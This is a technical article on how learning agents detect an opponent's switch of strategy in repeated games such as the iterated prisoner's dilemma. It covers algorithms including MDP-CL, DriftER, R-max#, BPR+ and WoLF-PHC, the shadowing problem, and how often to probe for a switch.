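# Detecting an opponent's switch to an unseen strategy and learning a response during play

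## Repeated games against an opponent that switches strategy

In multiagent learning, the branch of machine learning that studies agents learning alongside one another, a switching opponent is a player that uses one strategy for a while and then changes to another without notice. In this literature, "opponent" means the other player, whether a rival or a partner. For example, poker players change their style on purpose, buyers and sellers change how they bargain, and people who live with a service robot behave differently from one day to the next. An agent facing a switching opponent has to work out from the play itself whether the strategy has changed and, if so, find a good response.

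*A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers et al., 2017) defines a stochastic game, or Markov game, by a finite set of states, a set of players with their actions, a function giving the probability of each next state based on the current state and all players' actions, and a payoff function for each player. A repeated game is a stochastic game with a single stage game, which the same players play repeatedly, accumulating payoffs. A strategy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. It is stationary if its action probabilities depend on the current state but not on the round number. From here on, "strategy" refers to the opponent's rule and "policy" to the agent's.

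The best response to an opponent strategy $\sigma$ is the policy $\pi^*$ that maximizes the agent's expected payoff $u$, so that $u(\pi^*, \sigma) \ge u(\pi, \sigma)$ for every policy $\pi$. A switch is a sudden change from one stationary strategy to another, at a time unknown to the agent. The survey distinguishes switches from slow adaptation, in which a small bound limits how far the strategy can move between one round and the next; no such bound applies to a switch.

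### The iterated prisoner's dilemma

The usual test bed is the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each receives 3 points. If both defect, each receives 1. If only one defects, the defector receives 4 and the cooperator 0. Defecting therefore earns one point more in the current round whatever the other player does, yet two cooperators do better than two defectors. Cooperation is worth considering only because the game repeats and the opponent's next move can depend on the agent's last one.

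*An exploration strategy for non-stationary opponents* (Hernandez-Leal, Zhan et al., 2016) introduced the R-max# algorithm, and *Identifying and Tracking Switching, Non-Stationary Opponents* (Hernandez-Leal, Taylor et al., 2016) introduced BPR+. Both papers used these payoffs and built their switching opponents from the same three strategies. Tit-for-Tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the agent's previous move. Pavlov cooperates if both players made the same choice in the last round and defects otherwise. Bully always defects.

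The best response to Tit-for-Tat is to cooperate always, the best response to Pavlov is to play Pavlov too, and the best response to Bully is to defect always (in a long game, where a last-minute defection counts for little). The payoffs and the three rules determine what each of these policies earns per round in the long run, if play starts from mutual cooperation:

| Agent's policy | Against Tit-for-Tat | Against Pavlov | Against Bully |
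|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Play Pavlov | 3 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Always defect | 1 | 2.5 | 1 |

Cooperating and playing Pavlov are interchangeable in the first two columns only as long as nobody defects. If the agent defects once against Pavlov and then goes back to cooperating, Pavlov defects in every later round and the agent earns 0 from then on. An agent that plays Pavlov instead defects alongside its opponent for one round, earning 1, and then both return to cooperation. Against Tit-for-Tat, unconditional cooperation is the better response to a stray defection. The agent earns 0 for one round before mutual cooperation resumes, whereas playing Pavlov leads to a repeating cycle of 4, 1 and 0 points, an average of about 1.67 a round.

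### How a fixed opponent becomes a decision problem

While the opponent's strategy stays fixed, the agent can treat the opponent as part of its surroundings. What remains is a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of a single agent acting in a world with states. An MDP has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $T$ and a reward function $R$, and neither function changes over time. If the opponent plays action $b$ in state $s$ with probability $\sigma(b \mid s)$, the agent faces

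$$T_\sigma(s,a,s') = \sum_b \sigma(b \mid s)\,T(s,a,b,s'), \qquad R_\sigma(s,a) = \sum_b \sigma(b \mid s)\,R(s,a,b).$$

This is the induced MDP. Its optimal policy is the best response to $\sigma$, so any method that solves MDPs will find that response.

A repeated game has no states of its own, and the agent has to supply some. For the three strategies above, the last action of each player is enough, which gives four states. The opponent's next move in each of them is:

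| Last round (opponent, agent) | Tit-for-Tat | Pavlov | Bully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | cooperates | cooperates | defects |
| Cooperate, defect | defects | defects | defects |
| Defect, cooperate | cooperates | defects | defects |
| Defect, defect | defects | cooperates | defects |

The agent's own choice then determines the next state and the payoff. Against Tit-for-Tat, for example, from either state in which the agent last cooperated, cooperating again leads to mutual cooperation and 3 points, and defecting leads to "cooperate, defect" and 4 points. From either state in which the agent last defected, cooperating leads to "defect, cooperate" and 0 points, and defecting again leads to mutual defection and 1 point. All eight transitions have probability 1.

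This MDP is easy to solve by hand. Suppose the agent discounts each later round by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. From mutual cooperation, cooperating forever is worth $3/(1-\gamma)$. Defecting once and then returning to cooperation changes the next two rewards from 3 and 3 to 4 and 0, which is better only if $4 > 3 + 3\gamma$, or $\gamma < 1/3$. Permanent defection is worth $4 + \gamma/(1-\gamma)$ and beats cooperation under the same condition. So an agent with $\gamma > 1/3$ does best by cooperating with Tit-for-Tat.

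A lemma in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) shows that if the opponent's strategy looks back at most $\kappa$ rounds, then some best response depends on only those $\kappa$ rounds. So against an opponent that looks back one round, the agent can't do better by remembering more than the last round.

When the opponent switches strategy, the states and actions stay the same, but the transitions and rewards change. After a switch from Tit-for-Tat to Bully, cooperating from mutual cooperation leads to "defect, cooperate" with 0 points instead of back to mutual cooperation with 3. The policy that solved the old MDP may therefore not solve the new one. However, the switch doesn't necessarily affect every state. Tit-for-Tat and Bully behave identically in states where the agent last defected, so an agent that always defects against Bully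 can't detect a switch to Tit-for-Tat. This effect is known as shadowing.

### Three verdicts and what a mistake costs

During play, the agent must repeatedly decide whether the opponent has kept its strategy, switched to one the agent already knows, or switched to a new one. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues describe the problem in nearly these terms in the BPR+ paper. If nothing has changed, the agent carries on as before. If it recognises the new behaviour as a known strategy, it retrieves the matching response from the library of opponent models and responses it has built so far. If the strategy is new, it enters a learning phase, in which it gathers data and then computes a response.

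An agent that misses a switch keeps playing its best response to the old strategy, and how many points it loses depends on the two strategies. It loses 2 points a round if it keeps defecting after Bully has become Tit-for-Tat, and 1 if it keeps cooperating after Tit-for-Tat has become Bully. Missing a change from Tit-for-Tat to Pavlov during mutual cooperation loses it nothing, so looking for the switch can lower its score more than missing it would. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues' R-max# experiments included opponents that switched between random mixtures of Tit-for-Tat and Pavlov. Against them, R-max, an older learner that never revises a part of its model once it has enough data on it, averaged 2.86 to 2.91 points. R-max#, which keeps re-exploring in case something has changed, averaged 2.35 to 2.75. The best response was the same before and after the switch, so R-max had nothing to relearn.

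An agent that wrongly declares a strategy new enters a learning phase it does not need. If it explores with random moves, it earns 2 points a round against Tit-for-Tat instead of 3, and 0.5 against Bully instead of 1. The length of the phase matters more than the loss per round. In one BPR+ experiment, Bully first appeared at round 100, and the agent had learned a response by about round 160. When Bully returned at round 300, the agent needed about 3 rounds to pick the stored response. An agent that treats a returning strategy as new loses most of this speedup.

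An agent may also mistake a new strategy for a known one and play a response meant for a different opponent. *Scalable Opponent Strategy Estimation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) identifies this as a general weakness of library methods, which can fail when no single stored strategy closely matches the opponent. The mistake can also corrupt the stored models if the agent keeps updating them with new data. Gafni, Iyengar and Zeevi (2026), in *Data Reuse in Non-Stationary Learning*, study a simpler related problem, tracking a number that jumps between a few recurring values. Old observations speed up learning when an earlier value has returned, but contaminate the estimate when it has not. Mistaking a new strategy for a known one is probably more dangerous than the reverse, because an unnecessary learning phase eventually ends, whereas an agent that has misidentified its opponent may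 keep playing the wrong response until the next switch.

### The usual assumptions

The algorithms mostly share a few assumptions, the most important being that the opponent keeps each strategy for a long time. Mridul, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection in Multi-Agent MDPs*, point out that BPR+ and two other leading methods, MDP-CL and DriftER, need this because an opponent that switches often enough looks like one that plays at random. The required time depends on the method. The proof for R-max# requires the opponent to keep each strategy at least four times as long as the agent needs to try every action in every state often enough to count it as known.

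A related assumption is that the opponent does not switch strategies during the learning phase. If it did, the agent would fit a single model to two strategies. For example, if half the data came from Tit-for-Tat and half from Bully, the agent would infer that the opponent responds to cooperation by cooperating with probability one half. It would then compute a best response to a strategy the opponent never used.

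The agent also needs to know which features of the play make up the state, and an expert typically supplies them. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues called this a strong assumption and tested what happens when it fails, using more forgiving versions of Tit-for-Tat. Tit for Three Tats, for example, defects only after three defections in a row, so the best response is to defect twice, cooperate once and repeat. An agent that remembers only the last round cannot tell whether it has defected once or twice in a row, and R-max# with that much memory learned to alternate between the two actions instead. With two rounds of memory it could learn the full cycle. In games where this opponent changed to plain Tit-for-Tat halfway through, the longer memory raised the average reward from 2.73 to 2.83 at one setting of the algorithm. Against Tit for Two Tats, where one round of memory is enough, the longer memory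 lowered the average reward from 2.86 to 2.58 because the agent had more states to learn about.

These methods also do not expect the opponent to reason about the agent and time its switches accordingly.

### How experiments score an agent

Most experiments report the agent's average reward per round over 50 or 100 repetitions of the game. That average is hard to interpret by itself because the highest possible reward depends on the opponent. Experimenters therefore add an omniscient player, who knows every strategy and switching time and plays the best response immediately, and use its score as the maximum. The maximum is 2 against an opponent that plays Bully for half the game and Tit-for-Tat for the other half, and 3 against one that splits the game equally between Pavlov and Tit-for-Tat. For an opponent that divides its time equally between all three strategies, it is $(3+3+1)/3$, or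 about 2.33, and the omniscient players in the R-max# and BPR+ experiments with random switching score about 2.32 to 2.33.

Average reward combines several kinds of loss, so it helps to measure detection delay and false alarms as well. Detection delay is the number of rounds between a switch and its detection. A false alarm occurs when the agent declares a switch or a new strategy but nothing has changed. Reducing the delay tends to increase false alarms. An agent that declares a switch at every odd move detects real switches quickly but spends much of the game relearning what it knew.

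Quick detection also doesn't guarantee quick recovery. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) describes iterated prisoner's dilemma games in which the opponent switches from one classical strategy to another midway. The language models noticed the change within a few rounds but adapted less well than human players. Theoretical work usually measures regret, the reward lost compared with a stated benchmark, instead of average reward. DiGiovanni and Tewari bound regret for Markov games with switching opponents.

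### Learning without detecting: WoLF-PHC

An agent could also skip the verdicts and simply never stop learning. The usual example is WoLF-PHC ("win or learn fast, policy hill-climbing"), which Bowling and Veloso published in 2002. It builds on Q-learning, a method that keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the long-run reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$. After receiving reward $r$ and arriving in state $s'$, the agent moves that estimate part of the way towards what it has just observed:

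$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s',b) - Q(s,a)\bigr].$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $b$ ranges over the agent's own next actions. WoLF-PHC also keeps action probabilities for each state and shifts them towards the action with the highest estimate. The shift is small while the current policy has a higher value than the average of the agent's past policies ("winning") and large otherwise. In their survey, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues class the algorithm under "forget" because it overwrites old experience with recent experience and does not detect when a switch occurs.

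WoLF-PHC is the natural baseline because it needs only the agent's own rewards. It has no opponent model, no library and no alarm threshold to set. The difference between a detecting agent's score and WoLF-PHC's roughly measures the combined benefit of detection and explicit modelling.

WoLF-PHC handles sudden changes poorly. Bowling and Veloso designed it for opponents that adapt slowly, and after a switch its estimates can be wrong in several states at once, while each round corrects only one of them. Suppose again that the opponent switches from Bully to Tit-for-Tat while the agent is defecting. To find the better policy, the agent has to cooperate after mutual defection. That move earns 0 points and leads to a state whose estimated value still reflects Bully's defections. The agent has to visit that state repeatedly before the 3-point rewards beyond it raise the estimate for the first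 cooperative move. An agent with a model of the transitions can calculate the value of the full sequence at once. While learning the new response, WoLF-PHC also overwrites its old estimates, so it has to relearn its earlier response if the opponent returns to Bully.

WoLF-PHC scored low in the R-max# experiments, where the opponent switched strategy with a probability of 0.02, 0.015 or 0.01 in each of 1,000 rounds. It averaged 1.63 at all three rates, while the ceiling was about 2.32 and an agent that tossed a coin every round would average 1.5. Part of the shortfall came from deliberate exploration, since Hernandez-Leal and colleagues had WoLF-PHC move at random 20% of the time. If those moves fell evenly on both actions, they would lower an otherwise perfect player's average by about 0.14 points a round, roughly a fifth of the gap. The rest presumably came from slow and noisy relearning.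 The score did not rise when switches became half as frequent, which suggests that the algorithm had not settled on good policies within the 50 to 100 rounds that a strategy lasted on average.

Longer phases seem to help WoLF-PHC. When Hernandez-Leal and colleagues let the opponent keep each strategy for 200 rounds, WoLF-PHC averaged 1.77, compared with 2.17 for BPR+ and 2.32 for the omniscient player. Continuous adaptation can still beat an agent that keeps using an old model. In a bargaining game where the seller changed its pricing strategy every 100 negotiations, WoLF-PHC scored 647 points over 400 negotiations, compared with 535 for R-max and 789 for R-max#.

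## Testing whether the opponent still plays as modelled

Unlike WoLF-PHC, an agent that plays a best response to an explicit model has to decide whether its opponent has changed, because the response is only as good as the model. In the simplest case the agent has one model, one response and no library, so it can either keep the model or delete it and learn a new one. Two algorithms from the mid-2010s make this choice. MDP-CL fits a second model to recent play and compares it with the first, while DriftER keeps a single model and tracks how often its predictions are wrong.

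### MDP-CL: comparing two models

Hernandez-Leal, Munoz de Cote and Sucar published MDP-CL in 2014 (CL stands for "continuous learning"). The user chooses a window length $w$ and a threshold $\kappa$. As Hernandez-Leal and colleagues set it out in the R-max# paper, the algorithm then works as follows:

1. The agent moves at random for $w$ rounds.
2. It estimates the induced MDP by counting. If it took action $a$ in state $s$ on $n(s,a)$ occasions, and $n(s,a,s')$ of them led to state $s'$, the estimated transition probability is $n(s,a,s')/n(s,a)$. The estimated reward is the average reward on those occasions. The agent solves this MDP and starts playing the resulting policy.
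3. After another $w$ rounds, it fits a second model to recent play and computes the distance $d$ between the two models.
4. If $d > \kappa$, it deletes both models and goes back to random moves. Otherwise it keeps its policy and makes the next comparison $w$ rounds later.

An earlier method, the hidden-mode MDP, had to learn its model offline. In *Opponent Modeling against Non-stationary Strategies*, Hernandez-Leal (2015) writes that MDP-CL's advantages include learning during play and not needing the number of opponent strategies in advance.

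How well the comparison works depends on where in the window the switch falls. Suppose $w = 25$, the agent is cooperating with Tit-for-Tat, and the opponent changes to Bully 10 rounds into the current window. The second model then contains ten transitions from mutual cooperation back to mutual cooperation, one from mutual cooperation to "defect, cooperate", and fourteen in which the agent cooperates after "defect, cooperate" and Bully defects again. For the first of these state-action pairs, the estimated probability of returning to mutual cooperation has dropped only from 1 to 10/11. For the second, the two models give opposite predictions, since Tit-for-Tat would have gone back to cooperating. The agent has no recent data on the other six pairs because it has stopped exploring. The distance is 0.55 if it is defined as the average difference in probability over the two pairs with data. Averaging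 over all eight pairs, with missing data counted as no change, gives 0.14, so a sensible $\kappa$ for one definition would not work for the other.

If the opponent had switched one round before the end of the window, only one of the 25 transitions would have been odd. A change that small would fall below most thresholds, so the agent would play the wrong policy for another 25 rounds. A shorter window reduces this delay but leaves less data for each model, so the distances become noisier and the threshold needs retuning.

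In the prisoner's dilemma experiments with random switching, MDP-CL with $w = 30$ averaged 1.70, 1.79 and 1.84 points a round at switching probabilities of 0.02, 0.015 and 0.01. WoLF-PHC stayed at 1.63, so MDP-CL's lead grew from 0.07 to 0.21 points as switches became rarer. This is probably because MDP-CL makes 30 random moves after every alarm. At a switching probability of 0.02, a strategy lasts 50 rounds on average, which leaves the agent little time to use what it has learned.

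### DriftER: watching for wrong predictions

DriftER's test comes from machine learning research on concept drift, a change over time in the relation between the inputs and outputs of a prediction problem. In spam filtering, for example, drift occurs when spammers change their wording. One standard detector tracks the predictor's error rate as examples arrive. While the relation stays the same, the error rate should fall as the predictor improves. If the rate climbs past a threshold, the detector signals that the relation has changed and the predictor needs retraining.

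DriftER applies this to an opponent by using the learned MDP as the predictor. In *Detecting Switches Against Non-Stationary Opponents* (Hernandez-Leal, Zhan and colleagues, 2017), the agent solves the MDP after a learning phase and plays the resulting policy, with some continued exploration. Each round, it predicts the next state and scores the prediction as right or wrong. In a repeated game whose states are the players' last actions, predicting the next state means predicting the opponent's move, since the agent already knows its own.

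The agent then computes a 95% confidence interval for the error rate with a formula that Edwin Wilson published in 1927. If $k$ of the first $i$ predictions were wrong, so that $\hat p = k/i$, the upper end of the interval is

$$U_i = \frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2i} + z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{i} + \dfrac{z^2}{4i^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{i}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

The interval narrows as predictions accumulate. DriftER computes the change $\Delta_i = U_i - U_{i-1}$ and restarts the learning phase after $n$ positive changes in a row. The 2015 version restarts it if at least $m$ of the last $n$ changes are positive.

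Take an agent that has a correct model of Tit-for-Tat and always cooperates. In round 4 the opponent defects once by mistake, and from round 8 it plays Bully. The agent predicts cooperation every time, with these results:

| Round | Prediction | Wrong so far | Error rate | Upper bound | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0 | 0 | 0.793 | |
| 2 | right | 0 | 0 | 0.658 | −0.136 |
| 3 | right | 0 | 0 | 0.562 | −0.096 |
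| 4 | wrong | 1 | 0.25 | 0.699 | +0.138 |
| 5 | right | 1 | 0.20 | 0.624 | −0.075 |
| 6 | right | 1 | 0.17 | 0.564 | −0.061 |
| 7 | right | 1 | 0.14 | 0.513 | −0.050 |
| 8 | wrong | 2 | 0.25 | 0.591 | +0.078 |
| 9 | wrong | 3 | 0.33 | 0.646 | +0.055 |
| 10 | wrong | 4 | 0.40 | 0.687 | +0.042 |

In round 4, for example, $\hat p = 0.25$ and $i = 4$. The numerator is $0.25 + 0.480 + 0.641 = 1.371$, the denominator is 1.960, and the bound is 0.699. With $n = 3$, the agent ignores the isolated mistake in round 4 and restarts after round 10, when the opponent has played Bully for three rounds.

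In this table the bound falls after every right prediction and rises after every wrong one. That is true in general when the agent makes one prediction per round. $U$ is the error rate at which the observed number of errors lies exactly $z$ standard deviations below the expected number:

$$iU - k = z\sqrt{iU(1-U)}.$$

Another error adds 1 to the observed number of errors but only $U$ to the expected number, so the gap shrinks and $U$ has to rise to restore it. A correct prediction widens the gap by more than the standard deviation grows, so $U$ has to fall. An error doesn't raise $U$ if every prediction so far has been wrong, because $U$ is then already 1. Otherwise, $n$ successive rises are the same as $n$ successive wrong predictions, and the 2015 rule requires $m$ wrong predictions among the last $n$. The Wilson interval is useful for plotting how well the model is doing, but with one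 prediction per round it doesn't affect when the alarm goes off. It does matter if the agent makes several predictions per round, because $U$ then rises only if that round's share of errors is somewhat above the running average.

Late in a long game, a detector can find a switch sooner by testing whether the upper bound is rising instead of how high it is. After 1,000 correct predictions the bound is 0.4%, and three wrong ones raise it only to 0.9%. A detector that waited for the overall error rate to pass 20%, for example, would need about 250 errors in a row. DriftER with $n = 3$ restarts after three, however long the opponent has kept its strategy.

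The consecutive rule can be slow to detect a switch because a single correct prediction resets the count. If the opponent switches from Tit-for-Tat to cooperating at random half the time, the cooperating agent's predictions fail half the time, and three failures in a row take 14 rounds on average. Requiring three failures in the last five rounds would detect the switch sooner but raise more false alarms against an opponent that makes occasional mistakes. A theorem in the 2017 paper relates the choice of $n$ to how often the opponent errs or explores.

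### The Power TAC experiment

Power TAC simulates a retail electricity market in which competing brokers buy energy wholesale and sell it to customers. *Learning Against Non-Stationary Opponents in Double Auctions* (Hernandez-Leal, Taylor and colleagues, 2015) uses it to compare DriftER with MDP-CL and with the wholesale part of TacTex, the broker that won the 2013 competition. TacTex solves an MDP to set its bids but does not test whether an opponent has switched strategies.

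All three agents used TacTex's model of the market. The state is the number of hourly timeslots left before delivery, from six to one. The action is a limit price of 15, 20, 25, 30 or 35, which is the most the agent will pay. If a bid succeeds, the agent gets its energy and the sequence ends. If it fails, the agent moves one timeslot closer to delivery, and if it reaches delivery without energy, it pays a penalty. The agent estimates a bid's chance of success as the share of traded energy that cleared below the bid's limit price.

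The opponent was a rival buyer with a limit price of 20 until timeslot 100 and 34 afterwards. Bids of 25, 30 and 35 all beat a limit price of 20, but only 35 beats 34. Each buyer wanted more energy than the producers generated, so a higher bid from one left less for the other. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues gave the agents a learning phase of 25 timeslots because they had found that TacTex's prediction accuracy against a fixed opponent levelled off at about 68% by then.

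Over ten runs of 250 timeslots, DriftER took an average of 33.2 timeslots to detect the switch (standard deviation 13.6), and MDP-CL took 85.0 (standard deviation 55.0). MDP-CL compared its models every 25 timeslots, so waiting for the first comparison accounts for only 25 of the 85. The rest of the delay came from comparisons in which the distance stayed below the threshold, even though Hernandez-Leal and colleagues had picked the threshold that gave the best accuracy. DriftER also predicted more accurately (68% against 58%) and traded about 50% more energy.

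The difference in delay is large but based on only ten runs, and its standard 95% confidence interval is about 12 to 92 timeslots. DriftER was therefore very probably faster in this market, but its advantage could be small or large. The runs also tested only one switch, always at the same time and in the same direction.

The profits are less favourable to DriftER. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues measured them against the opponent with fixed prices and against a noisy version whose limit price varied by up to about 2.5 either way. The averages, presumably in thousands of euros, were as follows, with standard deviations in brackets:

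| Agent | Profit, fixed prices | Opponent's profit | Profit, noisy prices | Opponent's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TacTex | 219.0 (7.5) | 228.7 (31.7) | 198.0 (41.3) | 197.6 (24.8) |
| MDP-CL | 261.3 (65.8) | 253.5 (75.5) | 260.1 (75.0) | 305.6 (41.2) |
| DriftER | 253.0 (38.9) | 228.7 (64.2) | 255.9 (39.9) | 229.0 (38.2) |

If these figures also come from ten runs each, DriftER's lead over TacTex is about 2.7 standard errors with fixed prices and 3.2 with noisy ones, which is fair evidence that detecting switches increases profit. The two agents that detect switches, DriftER and MDP-CL, don't differ measurably in profit. MDP-CL's average is higher by 8 and 4, but the standard errors of those differences are about 24 and 27. Detecting the switch some 50 timeslots earlier did not measurably increase profit, perhaps because profit also depends on the customer market and on balancing charges.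 DriftER's results varied less from run to run, and it was the only agent that clearly earned more than the noisy opponent on average, although by only 27.

Hernandez-Leal and colleagues make stronger claims in their text than their averages support. They write that MDP-CL earned less than TacTex and that DriftER earned 80,000 euros more than its opponent, but the averages show MDP-CL ahead of TacTex by 42 and DriftER ahead of its fixed-price opponent by 24.

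### Rewards, actions and state transitions as signals

DriftER tests predictions of the next state. Other detectors use only the agent's rewards or only the opponent's actions, and each signal misses different changes.

Rewards are the easiest evidence to obtain, since every learning agent receives them. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agent can always infer the opponent's action from its own reward, because its four possible payoffs all differ. In other games, rewards are less informative. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. An agent that hunts hare gets the same reward whatever its partner does, so it cannot learn from its rewards that the partner has started hunting stag and that joining in would yield more. It could learn this by observing the partner's actions.

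Rewards also vary for reasons unrelated to any switch. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026), in *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tried to detect changes from rewards alone while two agents learned a cooperative task. One agent saw which coloured landmark was the goal and sent a message to the other, which had to move there. Halfway through 40,000 episodes, they changed either the landmark colours or the rewarded target. They applied a statistical test that compares the distribution of recent values with that of slightly earlier ones to three versions of the reward signal, with three runs per change.

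On raw episode rewards, the test detected each change in only one of three runs, after 4,178 and 18,424 episodes. On a moving average of the rewards, it raised an alarm within 52 and 104 episodes on average, but it had already raised about 300 false alarms in the 20,000 episodes before the change. At that rate of one every 67 episodes, an alarm would have come about as quickly by chance. On a measure of how sharply the moving average was changing, the test took about 250 to 260 episodes and raised only 8 to 11 false alarms beforehand, so chance is a poor explanation for the short delay. However, three runs are too few to estimate the typical delay well, and the standard deviation for the changed target was 196 episodes.

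The opponent's actions are a more direct signal, if the agent can see them. Mridul and colleagues, whose detector OPS-DeMo uses only observed actions, argue that reward-based tests suit games divided into episodes with regular rewards but work poorly in continuous play. However, a test on actions can miss a switch away from a strategy that is close to random. OPS-DeMo scores each action as one minus the probability that the model gave it. If the model predicts a 90/10 split between two actions, the score averages 0.18 while the model is right and 0.5 once the opponent starts choosing evenly. If the model predicts a 50/50 split, every action scores 0.5, even if the opponent begins to play the same action every time. A test on actions can also raise an alarm over a change that doesn't affect the agent's best response.

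State transitions are useful when the opponent's actions are hidden. The Power TAC agents never saw the rival's failed bids and had to infer its behaviour from whether their own bids succeeded. But transitions also depend on everything else in the environment. Seven energy producers and another buyer were also active in that market, and even against an opponent that never changed, the model was wrong about a third of the time. With so many routine errors, a detector must either wait longer before reporting a switch or raise more false alarms.

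All three signals come only from situations that the agent's own policy leads it into. *Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (2026) notes that when a system's dynamics change without warning, no test on passively collected data can detect the change if the old and new systems produce exactly the same distribution of outcomes under the current policy, however much data there is. This happens in shadowing, for example when the opponent switches from Bully to Tit-for-Tat while the agent always defects. The agent has to try a different action to detect the switch.

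### What later work kept

MDP-CL and DriftER are now mainly of historical interest, but later methods still separate the detector from the learner. Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues (2025) do so for bandits, problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards. Their method adds a change detector to any bandit algorithm designed for unchanging rewards, and neither part has to be redesigned for the other. OPS-DeMo tracks prediction errors, as DriftER did, but keeps a running error for every strategy in a stored set instead of for a single model.

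Later algorithms mostly abandoned the full restart. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues listed reusing the old model as future work in the Power TAC paper, and incremental MDP-CL, a 2014 extension of MDP-CL, kept its earlier models in case the opponent returned to an earlier strategy. DriftER did not keep earlier models, so if the Power TAC opponent had gone back to its first limit price, DriftER would have needed another 25 timeslots to relearn the market.

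## Exploring so that a switch becomes visible

### Shadowing

Under shadowing, MDP-CL, DriftER and any other test that relies on the data the agent happens to collect fail to detect the switch. When the opponent switches from Bully to Tit-for-Tat, its play differs only after the agent has cooperated, and an agent playing its best response to Bully has no reason to cooperate.

Whether shadowing occurs, and whether it matters, depends on the two strategies and their order. A switch from Tit-for-Tat to Bully shows up at once because the agent is cooperating and the opponent defects. A switch from Bully to Pavlov also shows up at once, since Pavlov cooperates after mutual defection. Switches between Tit-for-Tat and Pavlov stay hidden during mutual cooperation, but the agent still earns 3 points a round. Of the six switches among these strategies, only Bully to Tit-for-Tat is both hidden and leaves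 the agent earning less than it could.

Hernandez-Leal and colleagues measured that loss with BPR+. The agent already had models of all three strategies and a response to each, so it only needed to notice the change. The opponent switched from Bully to Tit-for-Tat halfway through a 100-round game. Over 100 repetitions, the agent averaged 0.99 points a round, about what it would earn by always defecting. It averaged 1.67 with drift exploration, which means continuing to explore after finding a good policy. The omniscient player scored 2.0. Against the other five switches, drift exploration lowered the agent's average score by at most 0.05 points a round.

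Shadowing can also come from the rules about what players see. In a poker experiment in *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026), the opponent stopped making an exploitable mistake midway through. The public record looked the same before and after, so a measure based on it could not detect the switch. As data accumulated, the apparent value of a response fitted to all the hands together rose while its actual value against the current opponent fell, and the gap between them grew from 0.38 to 0.51 times the ante.

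### How often to probe

An agent playing against Bully can check for a switch to Tit-for-Tat by cooperating once. This probe earns 0 points instead of 1, but the opponent's next move shows whether it has switched, since Tit-for-Tat will cooperate and Bully will not. If the agent never probes, it earns 1 point a round against Tit-for-Tat when it could earn 3.

Suppose the agent probes with probability $e$ in each round and the switch comes after $N$ rounds. It makes about $Ne$ probes before the switch, at a cost of 1 point each. After the switch it waits an average of $1/e$ rounds for its next probe and loses 2 points in each. Leaving out the one-round delay before the opponent's reply, the expected loss is

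$$L(e) = Ne + \frac{2}{e}.$$

Setting the derivative $N - 2/e^2$ to zero gives $e = \sqrt{2/N}$, where the loss is $2\sqrt{2N}$. For $N = 100$, the best rate is 0.14, or one probe every seven rounds, and the loss is about 28 points. Halving or doubling that rate raises the loss only to 35. If Tit-for-Tat stays for fewer than 14 rounds, the agent does better by never probing.

Regular probes are more efficient than random ones. If the agent probes every $k$ rounds, the next probe comes on average only $k/2$ rounds after a switch at an arbitrary time, so the loss is $N/k + k$. For $N = 100$, the best gap is 10 rounds, which reduces the loss to 20 points. Regular probes keep this advantage only if the opponent doesn't time its moves around the schedule.

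The square root also appears in bandit theory. In *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, Garivier and Moulines (2008) prove that no policy can keep its regret below the order of $\sqrt{T}$ in a game of $T$ rounds both when nothing changes and when an inferior option becomes the best one. An agent that seldom tries an inferior option must hardly try it at all during some stretch of the game, so it will probably miss a change that happens then. UCB, a standard algorithm for unchanging bandits that picks the option with the highest plausible reward, tries a bad option only about $\log T$ times. It can therefore lose on the order of $T/\log T$ points after a change, which is nearly proportional to the length of the game.

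To set the probe rate, the agent needs a rough estimate of $N$. Bandit algorithms with change detectors have the same difficulty because they usually add forced exploration and tune its amount using the number of changes, as *Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits* (2019) notes. Li, Hsieh and Huang (2024), in *Diminishing Exploration*, avoid needing this number by letting the gaps between forced trials grow with the square root of the time since the last alarm. In simulations with 20,000 rounds and four changes, this schedule gave lower regret than a constant rate of exploration.

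The same idea works in the prisoner's dilemma. If the agent probes with probability $1/\sqrt{t}$ in the $t$-th round since the last alarm, it makes about 19 probes in 100 rounds and then takes about 10.5 rounds to discover a switch. It loses about 40 points in total, compared with 28 for an agent that knew $N$ and probed at the best constant rate. Not knowing the switching time therefore adds about 12 points to the loss.

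### Random probing

The simplest form of drift exploration is ε-greedy play, in which the agent chooses a random action with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise follows its policy. With two actions, half of the random choices match the policy anyway, so a probe rate of 0.14 requires $\varepsilon = 0.28$. Softmax exploration instead chooses lower-valued actions less often. It chooses action $a$ in state $s$ with probability proportional to $\exp(Q(s,a)/\theta)$, where the temperature $\theta$ controls the amount of exploration. Cooperating once against Bully is worth 1 point less than defecting, so the agent cooperates with probability $1/(1+e^{1/\theta})$, which is 0.14 at $\theta = 0.55$.

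BPR+ also explored more when its recent rewards were low. This rule suits the prisoner's dilemma, where an agent earns 1 point a round when stuck in mutual defection and 3 in mutual cooperation. It helps explain why exploration reduced rewards so little against the other switches. In an unfamiliar game, though, the agent may not know which rewards count as low.

Hernandez-Leal and colleagues tested ε-greedy exploration in a bargaining game. The agent is a buyer who values an item at 10. At first the seller insists on 8, so the best response is to offer 8 immediately and earn 2. From the 100th negotiation, the seller will accept 6 if the buyer holds out until the third round of offers, so the buyer can earn almost 4. This switch is shadowed too, since the seller accepts an immediate offer of 8 both before and after it.

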